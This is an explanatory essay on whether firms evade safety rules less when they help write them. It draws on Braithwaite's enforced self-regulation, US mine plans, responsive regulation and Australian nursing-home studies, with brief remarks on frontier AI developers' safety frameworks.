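# Do firms evade safety rules less when they help write them? Evidence from high-hazard industries and what it implies for AI developers

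## Who writes a safety rule, and what counts as evading it

Safety regulations are binding rules that governments use to try to keep industries from harming workers, the public and the environment. Public authorities write most of these rules, but in some industries firms help write them. For example, a mine operator writes the plan for supporting its mine's roof, or a trade association draws up a code for its members. Supporters argue that firms follow rules they helped write, while critics answer that the firms may have written easier rules. A co-designed rule is a safety rule that the regulated firms helped write, whoever enforces it. An imposed rule is one whose content a public authority decides without giving the firms a formal part in the drafting.

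The dispute matters most in high-hazard industries, where accidents are rare and severe and the harm falls largely on outsiders, meaning people who don't make the firm's decisions. Le Coze and Journé, in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), include chemical plants, aircraft, mines, railways and shipping in this group, because each can suddenly harm others through explosion, poisoning, crash or spill. In a mine or on an offshore platform, the outsiders killed are mostly workers.

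The effect of a safety rule is hard to measure when the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are rare, as Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, and Thomas Menzies point out in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). A plant that goes ten years without an explosion may have followed a good rule, or ignored it and been lucky. Researchers therefore often count violations instead of accidents, but that method has its own problems.

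### Writing, checking and punishing

Margot Priest's *The Privatization of Regulation* (1997–98) divides a complete regulatory system into seven functions: making rules, communicating them, monitoring, acting on breaches, adjudicating, imposing sanctions and evaluating the results. A government can hand any of these functions to industry, but penal sanctions stay with the state. The choices that matter most for studying evasion are who writes the rule, who checks whether firms follow it, and who punishes those that do not. People who talk of "self-regulation" tend to treat these as a single choice, as if a firm that writes its own rule must also police itself.

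| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | Firms or their association | The association, an auditor it accepts, or nobody | No public authority; the association may expel a member | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental code |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm, with a public agency's approval | The agency, often alongside the firm's own inspectors | The state | Roof-support plans in US mines |
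| Negotiated rulemaking | A committee of firms, other affected groups and the agency | The agency | The state | US standards for leaking valves and pumps in chemical plants, which a committee negotiated around 1990 |
| Imposed rule after consultation | A public authority, once it has heard the firms | The agency | The state | The 1992 US rule on process safety in chemical plants |
| Imposed rule by statute | The legislature | The agency | The state | The US requirement of 1990 that new oil tankers have double hulls |

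American mine operators write some of the safety rules that the government enforces against them. They submit their own plans for ventilation, dust control and roof support, and must follow each plan once the regulator approves it. Priest reports that an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received 60 days in jail for not following a roof plan that the company had written and the Department of Labor had approved. The criminologist John Braithwaite based his model of enforced self-regulation partly on such cases.

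There is no sharp line between consultation and negotiation. An agency that consults firms still writes the rule itself, so the rule counts as imposed even if industry comments changed half the text. In negotiated rulemaking, the firms sit on the committee that drafts the proposal. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, prefers scales to categories. One scale measures autonomy from government, from rules private to a firm up to rules that a minister must approve. The other measures legal force. The strongest rules are formally binding. Weaker ones include codes that a firm may depart from if it can show another way of meeting the goal, and norms enforced only by ostracism.

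Whoever writes a safety rule does not always check compliance with it. The US Food and Drug Administration wrote a code of good practice for drug-testing laboratories, then required each laboratory to run an internal unit to check compliance. In France, the operator of a hazardous plant must submit a safety case, the firm's own structured argument, with evidence, that its operation is safe enough. Government inspectors scrutinise the document and can demand a second opinion from an outside expert, but the operator selects and hires that expert, as Le Coze and Journé describe.

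Enforcement varies in how regulators or others punish firms, as well as in who does the punishing. Under responsive regulation, inspectors start with persuasion and escalate to harsher sanctions only when a firm does not cooperate. They can do this whoever wrote the rule. A study that finds less evasion of firm-written rules therefore has to show that authorship made the difference, because those firms may also have had inspectors who were gentler or who watched them more closely.

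### Actions, results and management systems

Rules differ in what they require as well as in who wrote them. Coglianese's taxonomy, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) also uses, sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to the danger (micro) or the danger as a whole (macro).

Four types of safety rule could apply to a plant that compresses a flammable gas. A micro-means rule, which most people call prescriptive, might require an alarm beside every compressor and a monthly test of each one. Inspectors can verify compliance easily, but the plant can't use a better method. A micro-ends rule, or performance standard, might cap the concentration of gas in the compressor hall and let the plant choose how to meet the cap. This works only if somebody can measure the concentration reliably. A macro-means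 rule requires a management system, in which the plant must study every way gas could escape, write a plan to prevent it, carry out the plan and revise it at intervals. Such rules suit dangers that differ from site to site, though small firms may lack the staff to do the analysis. A macro-ends rule is a general duty to avoid harm, with a penalty if harm occurs. The National Academies caution that firms may discount this penalty, because they expect no accident or because bankruptcy would cap what they pay.

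Either a firm or an authority can write any of these. If the plant's engineers put the monthly alarm test into a plan that the agency approves, the firm has written a prescriptive rule for itself. By contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote the American process safety rule of 1992, a management rule that requires chemical plants to analyse their hazards, set operating and emergency procedures and audit themselves.

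The National Academies list "enforced self-regulation" and "safety case regulation" as common labels for macro-means rules, which confuses who writes a rule with what the rule requires. The two are easy to mix up because, under a management rule, the agency writes the duty to plan and the firm writes the plan. The firm has made a rule for itself only if the plan binds it. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, note that some management-based regimes do not require firms to implement their plans, so a firm in such a regime can shelve its plan without breaking the law.

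The type of rule also affects how firms evade it. Coglianese, in a chapter for Le Coze and Journé, observes that a firm can produce a required output while violating the spirit of the rule, and that management rules may lead to "window dressing", in which managers go through the motions of planning. Any difference in evasion between a co-designed management rule and an imposed prescriptive one could therefore come from who wrote the rule or from its type.

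### Four ways to fall short of an alarm rule

Evasion covers open non-compliance, concealment and gaming. The law might require the gas plant to keep a working alarm beside every compressor, test each alarm monthly and log the test. A plant that skips the tests and leaves the log blank is openly non-compliant. A supervisor who fills in the log for tests that nobody ran is concealing non-compliance. Gaming means meeting the literal requirements of a rule or test while defeating its purpose. For example, the plant might mount every alarm beside its compressor, as the rule requires, but in the draught of a ventilation fan, where escaping gas will seldom reach it. The alarm still passes its monthly test because the technician holds a sample of gas to the sensor, and the log accurately records the result.

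Defiance is a motive, and it can lie behind any of these acts. Managers who leave a log blank, falsify it or place an alarm badly are defiant if they do so because they reject the inspectorate's authority or think it unfair. Other managers may do the same things because they have calculated that the fine is cheaper than testing. A bigger fine ought to change the behavior of managers who calculate, but it may harden those who feel wronged. Helping to draft the rule might win over defiant managers, but it gives calculating ones no obvious reason to spend money on tests. Some breaches involve neither motive. A small plant may not understand the rule, or a sensor may fail between tests.

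Inspectors record the blank log as a violation, but they record the false log as compliance until somebody investigates, and they may always record the badly placed alarm as compliance. If a co-designed rule led plants to replace blank logs with false ones, the recorded compliance rate would go up.

### Why a compliance rate is not enough

Even an accurate record of compliance doesn't show how much the rule demanded. Treaties are an example, and they are thoroughly co-designed in the sense that they bind only the states that agree to them. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) separates compliance, which is whether behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which is how far the rule changes behaviour in the desired way. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so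 compliance was almost perfect but the quotas restrained whaling very little. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data, so the record was also partly false. States can even comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet republics collapsed, pollution fell along with output, and Raustiala notes that this alone put them in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties.

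Downs, Rocke and Barsoom turned this into a general objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Earlier researchers had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his co-authors accepted the finding but rejected that conclusion, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

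Applied to firms, this is the weaker-law mechanism, in which compliance rises because industry input made the rule less demanding. One competing explanation is the legitimacy mechanism, in which having a say makes a firm accept the regulator's authority and so comply more. The other is the better-law mechanism, in which compliance rises because industry input made the rule more workable without lowering protection. All three would produce the same high compliance rate.

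There is reason to suspect the weaker-law mechanism in particular. Carrigan and Harrington say that self-regulation often serves to dissuade an agency from imposing stricter rules. Ogus reports the worry that self-regulation is captured from the start, meaning that the rule-maker serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The parallel with treaties is limited, however, because an agency that must approve a firm's plan can send back a weak one, while states negotiating a treaty have no higher authority to do that.

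Comparing rules fairly requires multiplying compliance by stringency, the risk reduction a rule would deliver if every firm followed it fully. (Carrigan and Harrington define stringency more broadly to include how inspectors apply the rule, but that would count enforcement twice here.) In an invented example, each firm in an industry causes 100 units of harm without a rule. An imposed rule cuts this to 40 in the firms that comply, and 60% do. A co-designed rule cuts it only to 60, but 90% comply. If the other firms still cause 100 units, both rules reduce harm by an average of 36 units per firm.

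- Imposed rule: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64
- Co-designed rule: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64

Average harm is the same under both rules, although their compliance rates differ by 30 percentage points. Average harm equals 100 × (1 − *s* × *c*), where *s* is the share of harm that the rule removes in a complying firm and *c* is the share of firms that comply. For both rules, *s* × *c* is 0.36. The imposed rule is one and a half times as stringent, so the co-designed rule needs one and a half times the compliance to match it. Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so if the co-designed rule had cut harm only to 65 in complying firms, average harm would have been higher than under the imposed rule even if every firm had complied. Where firms already comply well with imposed rules, co-design can reduce evasion only a little, so a co-designed rule can be only slightly less stringent without increasing average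 harm.

Regulators make this kind of calculation. In its *Guidelines for Estimating and Applying Rule Effectiveness for Ozone/CO State Implementation Plan*, from about 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to reduce the expected effect of their air-pollution rules to account for non-compliance and equipment failure. The default was to multiply the expected effect by 80%, so a control that removes 95% of a pollutant on paper was counted as removing 76% in practice, leaving 24% to escape instead of 5%.

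The agency also weighted plants by how much each would emit without controls. In its worked example of ten plants, the simple average of the effectiveness scores is 81%, but the weighted average is 86% because the largest plant complied fully. The invented example above treats all firms as equally dangerous. The EPA also allowed states to leave rare catastrophic releases out of the assessment unless they formed a pattern. That is reasonable for smog, which builds up from routine emissions, but safety rules in high-hazard industries exist to prevent those rare releases. A 90% compliance rate there offers little reassurance if the other 10% includes the plants most likely to explode.

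### The argument in five premises

The case for letting firms help write safety rules depends on a series of claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The first two claims below make up the legitimacy mechanism. If they were false, co-designed rules might still work better through the better-law mechanism, without changing any manager's attitude, but that would not be the usual argument.

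1. Having a say in a rule makes a firm more committed to keeping it.
2. That commitment lowers evasion, including concealment and gaming, beyond what inspection and punishment achieve.
3. Industry's part in the drafting does not weaken the rule by more than the better compliance gains.
4. All this remains true where hazards are severe and a single evading firm can cause a disaster.
5. It also holds for the developers of the most capable AI models, who have written their own frontier safety frameworks, the published accounts of how they will test for severe risks and respond to them.

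## Enforced self-regulation and the claim that firms keep rules they wrote

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued that companies would be more committed to rules they had written themselves and designed a legal scheme around that idea. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies and with many government officials.

He started from the premise that governments could never afford enough inspectors. The American securities dealers' association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while government inspectors reached only 5.5% of the dealers outside it the following year. Industry could clearly inspect itself more often than the state could, but companies would not necessarily act on what they found. A voluntary programme tends to stop the violations that cost a company money and to ignore many that save it money. He therefore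 proposed to keep the company's own rules and inspectors but back both with the criminal law.

### The scheme step by step

For a plant that compresses flammable gas, the scheme would work like this:

1. The law orders the company to write safety rules for its own plant, such as where to put gas alarms and how often to test them.
2. Citizens' groups and other outsiders comment on the draft.
3. A public agency approves the rules, or returns them for revision if they are too weak. It judges them against minimum standards set by the legislature.
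4. The company sets up a compliance group, independent of its production managers, to inspect the plant. Government inspectors mainly audit this group, and make occasional spot checks of the plant itself.
5. If managers overrule the group, for example by leaving an alarm broken, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
6. The state can prosecute any breach of the approved rules.

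The scheme depends heavily on the legislated minimum, since without one an agency would have little to judge a draft against. Braithwaite suggested several forms this minimum could take in coal mining, where American underground miners died at about four times the British rate in 1974. Congress could forbid the agency to approve a company's rules unless it expected them to make mines safer than the existing mining law did, or tell the agency to halve deaths and injuries by a given year. He ruled out local bargaining over some limits, such as the one on coal dust concentration, and thought any mine unable to meet the national limit should close.

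Under Braithwaite's compromise, the director has to report only when managers override the compliance group, so the group's reports stay secret as long as managers do what it tells them. He was responding to a problem that the Food and Drug Administration had met when it made drug-testing laboratories set up internal quality units. Companies objected that the units would stop writing frankly if government inspectors could read their reports, and the agency agreed not to ask for them.

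No industry used the whole scheme in 1982, but parts of it were already law. For example, oil companies had to write plans for preventing spills and faced penalties of $5,000 a day for not following them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill. California's SB 53 similarly binds frontier AI developers to safety documents that no agency approves beforehand. Without the scheme's approval step, no agency checks how strong a plan is until something goes wrong.

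### Three separate reasons to expect less evasion

Braithwaite's best-known reason for expecting less evasion is that managers will find it harder to dismiss a rule they wrote. Two other reasons were that the rules would fit the company better and that inspectors would see more.

A rule for a single company can be short and specific, but governments that write one rule for every company tend to make it either vague or very long. Company accounts are his example of vagueness. Most countries require them to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards, and a company in court can easily find an eminent accountant to say that its methods qualify. With detailed rules, wording that closes a gap for one company may open one for another, and lawyers can play provisions off against each other. If each company wrote specific accounting rules and the agency approved them, a court would only have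 to decide whether the company had followed them.

A company's own inspectors have advantages that government inspectors lack. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the American parent company came twice a year without warning and usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. An American drug executive told him that employees were told to answer only what government inspectors asked, but the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. Another manager suspected that laboratory staff would record weak samples as full strength, so he slipped in weak samples to see whether they noticed. Government inspectors had no legal power to run such a test.

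Only the commitment argument depends on who wrote the rule. A government can tailor rules itself, as American regulators did with water-pollution permits, which varied greatly from plant to plant. It can also make a company's inspectors enforce a government rule, as the Food and Drug Administration did in the laboratories. If evasion fell after a country adopted the whole scheme, better-fitting rules or better-informed inspectors might explain the entire decline.

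Tailoring rules to each firm might allow stricter rules. Braithwaite borrowed an argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a standard makes compliant firms do more but also leads more firms to decide that breaking it is cheaper. Past some point, tightening it reduces total protection. An old factory usually reaches that point sooner than a new one, so an agency that approved each firm's rules separately could demand more of the new factory without driving the old one into evasion. To do this well, the agency would have to know each firm's compliance costs, which every firm has a reason to exaggerate.

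### Does writing a rule create commitment?

Some drug company executives told Braithwaite that safety was the regulator's problem. One said that if his company faked a research result, it was up to the health department to find out: "It's not our responsibility. That's their job." Braithwaite thought joint drafting would make that attitude harder to keep up, and that managers who had written a law could hardly excuse breaking it by calling it stupid. He supported this with a 1969 review by the psychologist Victor Vroom, who found that people who take part in a decision tend to accept it more and carry it out better.

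Vroom reviewed research on people inside organisations, and his findings may not apply to companies dealing with a government. The technician who has to test gas alarms seldom drafts the rule about them, so to the technician the rule comes from outside whether a company lawyer or the government wrote it. When Braithwaite asked a production manager in Guatemala whether the auditors from headquarters were on the same team, the manager called them "a pain in the ass". *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which incorporates a revised version of the 1982 article, quotes construction workers who took correction from a fellow worker but resented it from the company's safety engineer. If participation works as Vroom found, the people who will have to follow a rule most need a part in drafting it.

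Braithwaite conceded that commitment will be weaker when the agency vetoes a company's draft and then approves rules the company likes less. He gave this point one sentence, but it is a serious problem for the argument. The agency prevents weak rules by vetoing them, so commitment should be strongest where it accepts whatever companies propose, including rules that are too weak. A veto can still be worthwhile if the stricter rule makes up for the extra evasion.

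Research on fair procedures makes the concession less damaging. In *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, a paper for the OECD, Braithwaite (1993) reported that people's acceptance of a legal outcome depends much less on whether they won than on whether they thought the procedure was fair. They are more likely to think it fair if they have some control over it. A company whose draft is sent back may therefore accept the final rule if the agency listened to it and treated it impartially. But an agency can do that when it writes the rule itself, so it might win much of the commitment without letting the company write anything.

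The same paper separates belief in a law's detailed rules from belief in its purpose. Braithwaite's example is a truck driver who takes every rest break the law requires but believes he can drive well after an all-night party. Managers who write a rule might likewise commit to its wording but not its purpose. In a high-hazard plant, that would reduce open violations without making anyone look for dangers the rule missed.

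Writing the rules might also help firms comply because people usually understand a rule they wrote. Braithwaite considered misunderstanding a badly underestimated cause of non-compliance. A review of tax audits at Australia's 100 largest companies found that most of the problems arose because companies and the tax office read the law differently. Firm-written rules could reduce that kind of breach without changing anyone's attitude.

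### The evidence from American mines

Braithwaite drew some early evidence from American mines. Under the mining act of 1977, a mine operator or the miners' representative could petition to replace a federal safety standard with another method. The government could agree if the new method protected miners at least as well, or if the standard would have made that mine more dangerous. By 1982 it had approved about 600 petitions but had fined companies for breaking the substitute standards in only a few instances. Officials attributed the lack of citations to the companies' commitment to rules they had sought themselves.

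They may have been right, but the low number of citations could have other causes. Companies asked only for changes they wanted, and it takes less commitment to keep using a method that is cheaper or more convenient. If the new method was also as safe as the old one, the better-law mechanism explains the record. Officials spent about three working days on each petition, and if they sometimes misjudged a method's safety, the weaker-law mechanism explains part of the record. Companies with the staff to prepare a petition may also have been more careful to begin with, and inspectors may have checked less closely when their own agency had approved the method.

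Braithwaite didn't report how many inspections took place or the citation rate for ordinary standards in the same mines, so it isn't clear that the number of citations was unusually low. When Ayres and Braithwaite reused the passage ten years later, they still mentioned the 600 petitions and the few fines but left out the sentence about commitment.

Companies did worse at following their roof-support plans. From December 1979, courts convicted companies in several cases, partly for departing from approved plans. In the case of the jailed Vanhoose official, the breach led to a roof fall that killed one miner and injured another. These companies were breaking rules meant to prevent roof falls, the leading cause of fatal accidents in mines. A handful of convictions can't establish how common this was, but they do show that firms sometimes break even life-and-death rules that they wrote.

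The companies may also have written little of their dust-control plans themselves. About 90% of the plans were agency questionnaires that the companies had filled in. Officials could take up to 30 working days to approve an innovative plan, but they approved most plans in only a couple. Filling in a form is unlikely to produce the commitment that Vroom found among people who had taken part in a decision.

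The agency also did not always catch plans that were too weak. Federal officials told Braithwaite that protests by local miners had forced it to reverse its approval of roof plans. One coal-mining official blamed the country's last four major disasters on "a weak plan", while Braithwaite attributed them mainly to poor execution of the overall safety plan. Better compliance would prevent deaths caused by ignoring a good plan, but even perfect compliance would not prevent deaths caused by a weak one.

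### Writing the loophole into the rule

Braithwaite himself raised the objection that companies would write their rules in ways that helped them evade the spirit of the law. A company's lawyers would spend longer on its rules than any government employee could, and would slip in provisions whose effect the agency would not notice. Some companies might write no rules at all, and he suggested punishing this more severely than breaking a written rule.

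Suppose the gas plant drafts a rule that lets it mount its alarms in the draught of the ventilation fans, where they seldom detect gas, and the agency approves it. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the state prosecutes companies only for violating their own rules, so the plant can follow this one without fear of prosecution. The evasion happened during drafting, so inspectors will record perfect compliance. A researcher who counts violations will conclude that firms evade less when they write the rules.

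Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. He thought companies would find ways around any system, but suspected that simple rules over which businesses had considerable control would be no easier to evade than complex rules over which they had less, because complexity so often makes conviction impossible. Simplicity helps against a company that breaks its rule, but not against one whose rule already permits what it wants to do.

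Braithwaite's better point was that industry shapes government rules too. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association recalled commenting on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years, and said that every one adopted a significant part of the association's suggestions. The realistic comparison is often between rules that companies draft openly and rules that they influence through lobbying. Whether companies evade one kind more than the other is a question that he wrote "can only be answered empirically".

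The compliance group might catch some of what the agency misses, but managers can put pressure on it. Readers of drafts of the 1982 article worried about this most. Even if the group controlled its own budget and promotions, managers could give its staff bad offices or refuse their travel requests. Braithwaite replied that he had seen many drug companies where tough compliance groups often beat executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. He added that the miners who examine American coal mines before each shift regularly record serious violations, although they surely miss or omit some. This is useful evidence that internal inspectors can stand up to managers, but it comes largely from the drug industry, where, as he noted, the more reputable companies were the ones with such groups.

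### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, joined Braithwaite in building a broader theory of responsive regulation around the scheme. Its best-known part is the enforcement pyramid. An agency starts at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, the agency moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent revocation. Once the company complies, the agency moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to stay at the base, because companies would know that harsher penalties could follow.

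The agency needs the middle levels as well as the top. If its only sanction is closing the plant, it can't credibly threaten that over a missed alarm test. Scott, in *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid". He considers the pyramid in Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007 well structured, because the regulator can use compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices before it resorts to criminal prosecution. Some lawyers object that responsive enforcement treats similar breaches differently. Scott suggests that agencies answer this objection by publishing their enforcement policies and practices.

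Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base, and enforced self-regulation is one level up. The two levels above that are government-written rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. An industry that abuses the freedom to write its own rules can lose it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep those rules even if they don't feel committed to them, and the threat alone could explain a fall in evasion under such a regime.

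### The repeated game

The reasoning behind the pyramid comes partly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Ayres and Braithwaite took a game from the political scientist John Scholz in which an agency regulates a firm's sulphur pollution. The firm can cut pollution in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule to the letter.

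| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Evasion saves the firm $1 million in either column, and strictness gains the agency 25 tons in either row. The result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

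Repetition can change the result. Suppose the agency starts out flexible and then copies the firm's previous move, a strategy called tit for tat. A firm that evades once saves $1 million. If it then goes back to cooperating, it pays $4 million instead of $2 million in the next round, because the agency responds to the evasion by being strict. Evading therefore doesn't save the firm money overall if it values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today, after allowing for the chance that there will be no next round.

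This calculation assumes that the agency can see what the firm did. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that regulators rarely know this, and that firms conceal evidence and sometimes deceive them outright. A firm that hides its evasion keeps saving $1 million every round. The pyramid therefore works better against open non-compliance than against concealment, and it helps least where the first sign of evasion is a disaster.

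The game also leaves out every motive except money and pollution control. In Braithwaite's research on nursing homes, managers often agreed to costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, saying that the law required the changes or that residents would benefit. Regulators can keep the goodwill of such people through persuasion and use the upper levels of the pyramid against those who would exploit that approach. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

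None of this tested the theory, and tests of responsive enforcement came later. A survey of 96 Australian agencies had identified a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, which fits the pyramid, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others.

### A third party at the table

When the same officials deal with the same few companies year after year, cooperation grows, and so does the risk that the companies will capture the agency. The Australian survey found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few companies in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to them, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that either healthy cooperation or capture could explain this pattern. In Scholz's game, the harmful kind of capture occurs when the agency stays flexible while the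 firm evades, which removes only 50 tons of pollution, the worst result for the public.

Their remedy is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group real power as a third party. The group gets all the information the agency has, takes part in the agency's negotiations with the company, and has the same right as the agency to take the company to court. In workplace safety the group would often be a trade union. Its representative could accompany the inspector round the plant, attend the meeting afterwards, and prosecute if the inspector let a serious violation pass. A company that wanted to evade the rules would have to win over the union as well as the agency. If several groups had these rights, it would have to win over all of them, and members of a group whose leaders were won over could replace those leaders or start a rival group.

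A group with such powers could also wreck cooperation by prosecuting companies that were behaving well. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this mainly from groups with no real influence, because a symbolic victory in court is often the only kind they can win. Scholz's comparison of 34 American states gave them some doubt, because it found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved. They answered that he had measured involvement by counting workers' complaints, which poor enforcement may provoke, and that a right to complain falls far short of tripartism. Even so, they described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

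When firms write the rules, a third party can help most before the agency approves them. For example, a union whose members know which way the fans blow could object to where the gas alarms are placed while the rule is still a draft. The miners who forced the agency to reverse its approval of roof plans had such local knowledge but had no formal seat in the negotiations. Ayres and Braithwaite called compulsory tripartism the best hope for making enforced self-regulation work in many fields, including workplace safety. They also warned that it will fail where the weaker party has no power or information of its own, so it cannot work for hazards that only the company understands.

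## How firms respond to imposed rules: defiance, gaming and deterrence

Co-design is worth adopting only if it works better than imposing rules, the usual alternative. Its supporters argue that imposed rules provoke defiance, and research on nursing homes, factories and car makers gives this some support. But the research also shows that inspectors can reduce harm even when firms had no part in writing the rules, and that firms often game rules for reasons that have little to do with resentment.

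### Why managers resist

Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, sorts people's attitudes to an authority into five "motivational postures". She applied them to nursing homes in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), which she wrote with John Braithwaite and the criminologist Toni Makkai.

- Commitment: the manager shares the regulator's goals and feels obliged to help meet them.
- Capitulation: the manager accepts the regulator's authority and does what it asks, with or without enthusiasm.
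- Resistance: the manager thinks the regulator is unfair or overbearing and pushes back.
- Disengagement: the manager has stopped caring what the regulator thinks.
- Game-playing: the manager treats the law as something to get around.

Having a say in the rules should reduce resistance more than it reduces disengagement or game-playing. If a gas plant manager writes angry letters about where the inspectorate wants alarms installed, the inspectorate can still win the manager over with a good answer. Disengaged managers and game-players want nothing from the inspectorate, so consulting them gives them little reason to behave differently.

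The American psychologist Tom Tyler developed the leading theory of why people accept an authority. He argues that they judge it by its procedural justice, meaning how fairly it makes decisions and treats people. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and a co-author say people look for a chance to speak, neutral decisions, respect, and motives they can trust. According to Parker and Nielsen's summary of Tyler's findings in *The Fels Effect* (2011), people who see a regulator as fair are more likely to comply even when complying leaves them worse off.

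Tyler's theory is mainly about individuals, but a resentful company can shift the burden of a penalty onto other people, which a resentful individual usually can't. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, quote the head of an American nursing-home trade association on how an owner responds to a fine that seems unfair: "he'll spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". A trade association has an interest in smaller fines, but the warning is plausible. If it is right, a harsh penalty could hurt the people the rule is meant to protect.

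### Fear of punishment in Australian nursing homes

A series of scandals over neglected residents in Australian nursing homes in the 1980s led the federal government to introduce 31 standards in 1987, on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. Teams of inspectors, each with at least one nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in a home and rated it on every standard, for a total score from 0 to 31. The scores were unusually reliable. When independent nurses rated the same homes on the same day, their scores correlated with the inspectors' at 0.93 or higher.

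John Braithwaite and Makkai studied 410 of these homes. A director of nursing ran each one and usually had direct control over the whole staff, an average of about forty people. A director's fears and resentments should therefore affect compliance more directly than those of a chief executive in a large company.

Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, tested whether directors who expected worse punishment ran more compliant homes. They asked each director to imagine a home that kept failing six standards, and to estimate three things for each of five sanctions:

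1. the chance that the government would find out
2. the chance that it would then impose the sanction
3. how severe the sanction would be, compared with losing government funding for new residents

The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the chance of a sanction once detected times the severity of that sanction. On average, directors put the chance of detection by the federal government at 76% and the chance that it would then cut off all funding at 42%. The median director thought losing all funding would be five times as bad as losing funding for new residents. For a director who gave exactly these answers, the expected penalty would be 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6 times as bad as the certain loss of funding for new residents.

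The total expected cost of all five sanctions was almost unrelated to compliance. Its correlation was −0.01 with the inspectors' ratings and 0.02 with the directors' own ratings of their homes. Homes complied slightly more when their directors thought state governments, which kept some older powers, were likely to detect breaches. But that correlation was only about 0.1, accounting for 1% of the variation in compliance, and it disappeared in the fullest statistical model. Braithwaite and Makkai found no stronger effect among the directors who should have been most sensitive to sanctions, such as owners and heads of for-profit homes. A follow-up with later inspections, Makkai and Braithwaite's *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), again found partial support for the idea that directors comply more when they think detection is likely.

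These results don't show that the homes would have behaved just as well without inspectors or penalties. Every home faced the same federal inspection programme, and Braithwaite and Makkai thought directors greatly overestimated their chances of being caught and punished. The study therefore compared very worried directors with slightly less worried ones, rather than with directors who had nothing to worry about.

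### Fair treatment and a sense of control

Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later, which allowed Makkai and Braithwaite to test whether fair treatment improved compliance. They surveyed directors who had stayed in post and combined the answers into a fairness score from 0 to 10, which covered consistency, impartiality, respect for rights, the ease of correcting mistakes, and control over the inspection. They then compared homes that had started at the same level of compliance.

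Across the 192 homes in the analysis, each extra point in directors' ratings of how fairly they were treated went with an improvement of 0.15 points on the 31-point compliance scale. The standard error was 0.20, so the true effect could easily be zero. Perceived fairness was much more clearly related to directors' satisfaction with the regulatory system, with a correlation of 0.54. The correlation between satisfaction and the home's latest compliance score was only 0.15.

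Control was the exception, as homes improved more when their directors felt they had it. Makkai and Braithwaite measured it by asking directors whether inspectors had given them enough opportunity to put their point of view, had taken notice of it, and had let it influence the ratings. Of the nursing home results, this one comes closest to the claim that firms comply better when they have a say.

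It is still weak evidence for that claim. Directors answered these questions after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Makkai and Braithwaite also tested several aspects of fairness, and only control predicted compliance, which makes a chance result more likely. They considered whether persuasive directors had talked inspectors into higher ratings, but thought the close agreement between independent raters counted against this. They called for experiments to settle the direction of causation.

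Even if feeling in control did improve compliance, the directors' control was limited to the inspection. They could dispute a rating and discuss how to fix a problem, but they could not change the standards, which the government had already written. Inspectors can listen in this way whoever wrote the rules, so the result supports better enforcement of imposed rules at least as much as it supports co-design.

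Praise had a stronger effect than fairness. Makkai and Braithwaite asked inspectors how often they did things like give credit for good work or encourage a home that was improving. A one-standard-deviation increase in a team's praise score went with an improvement of about 1.5 points on the compliance scale.

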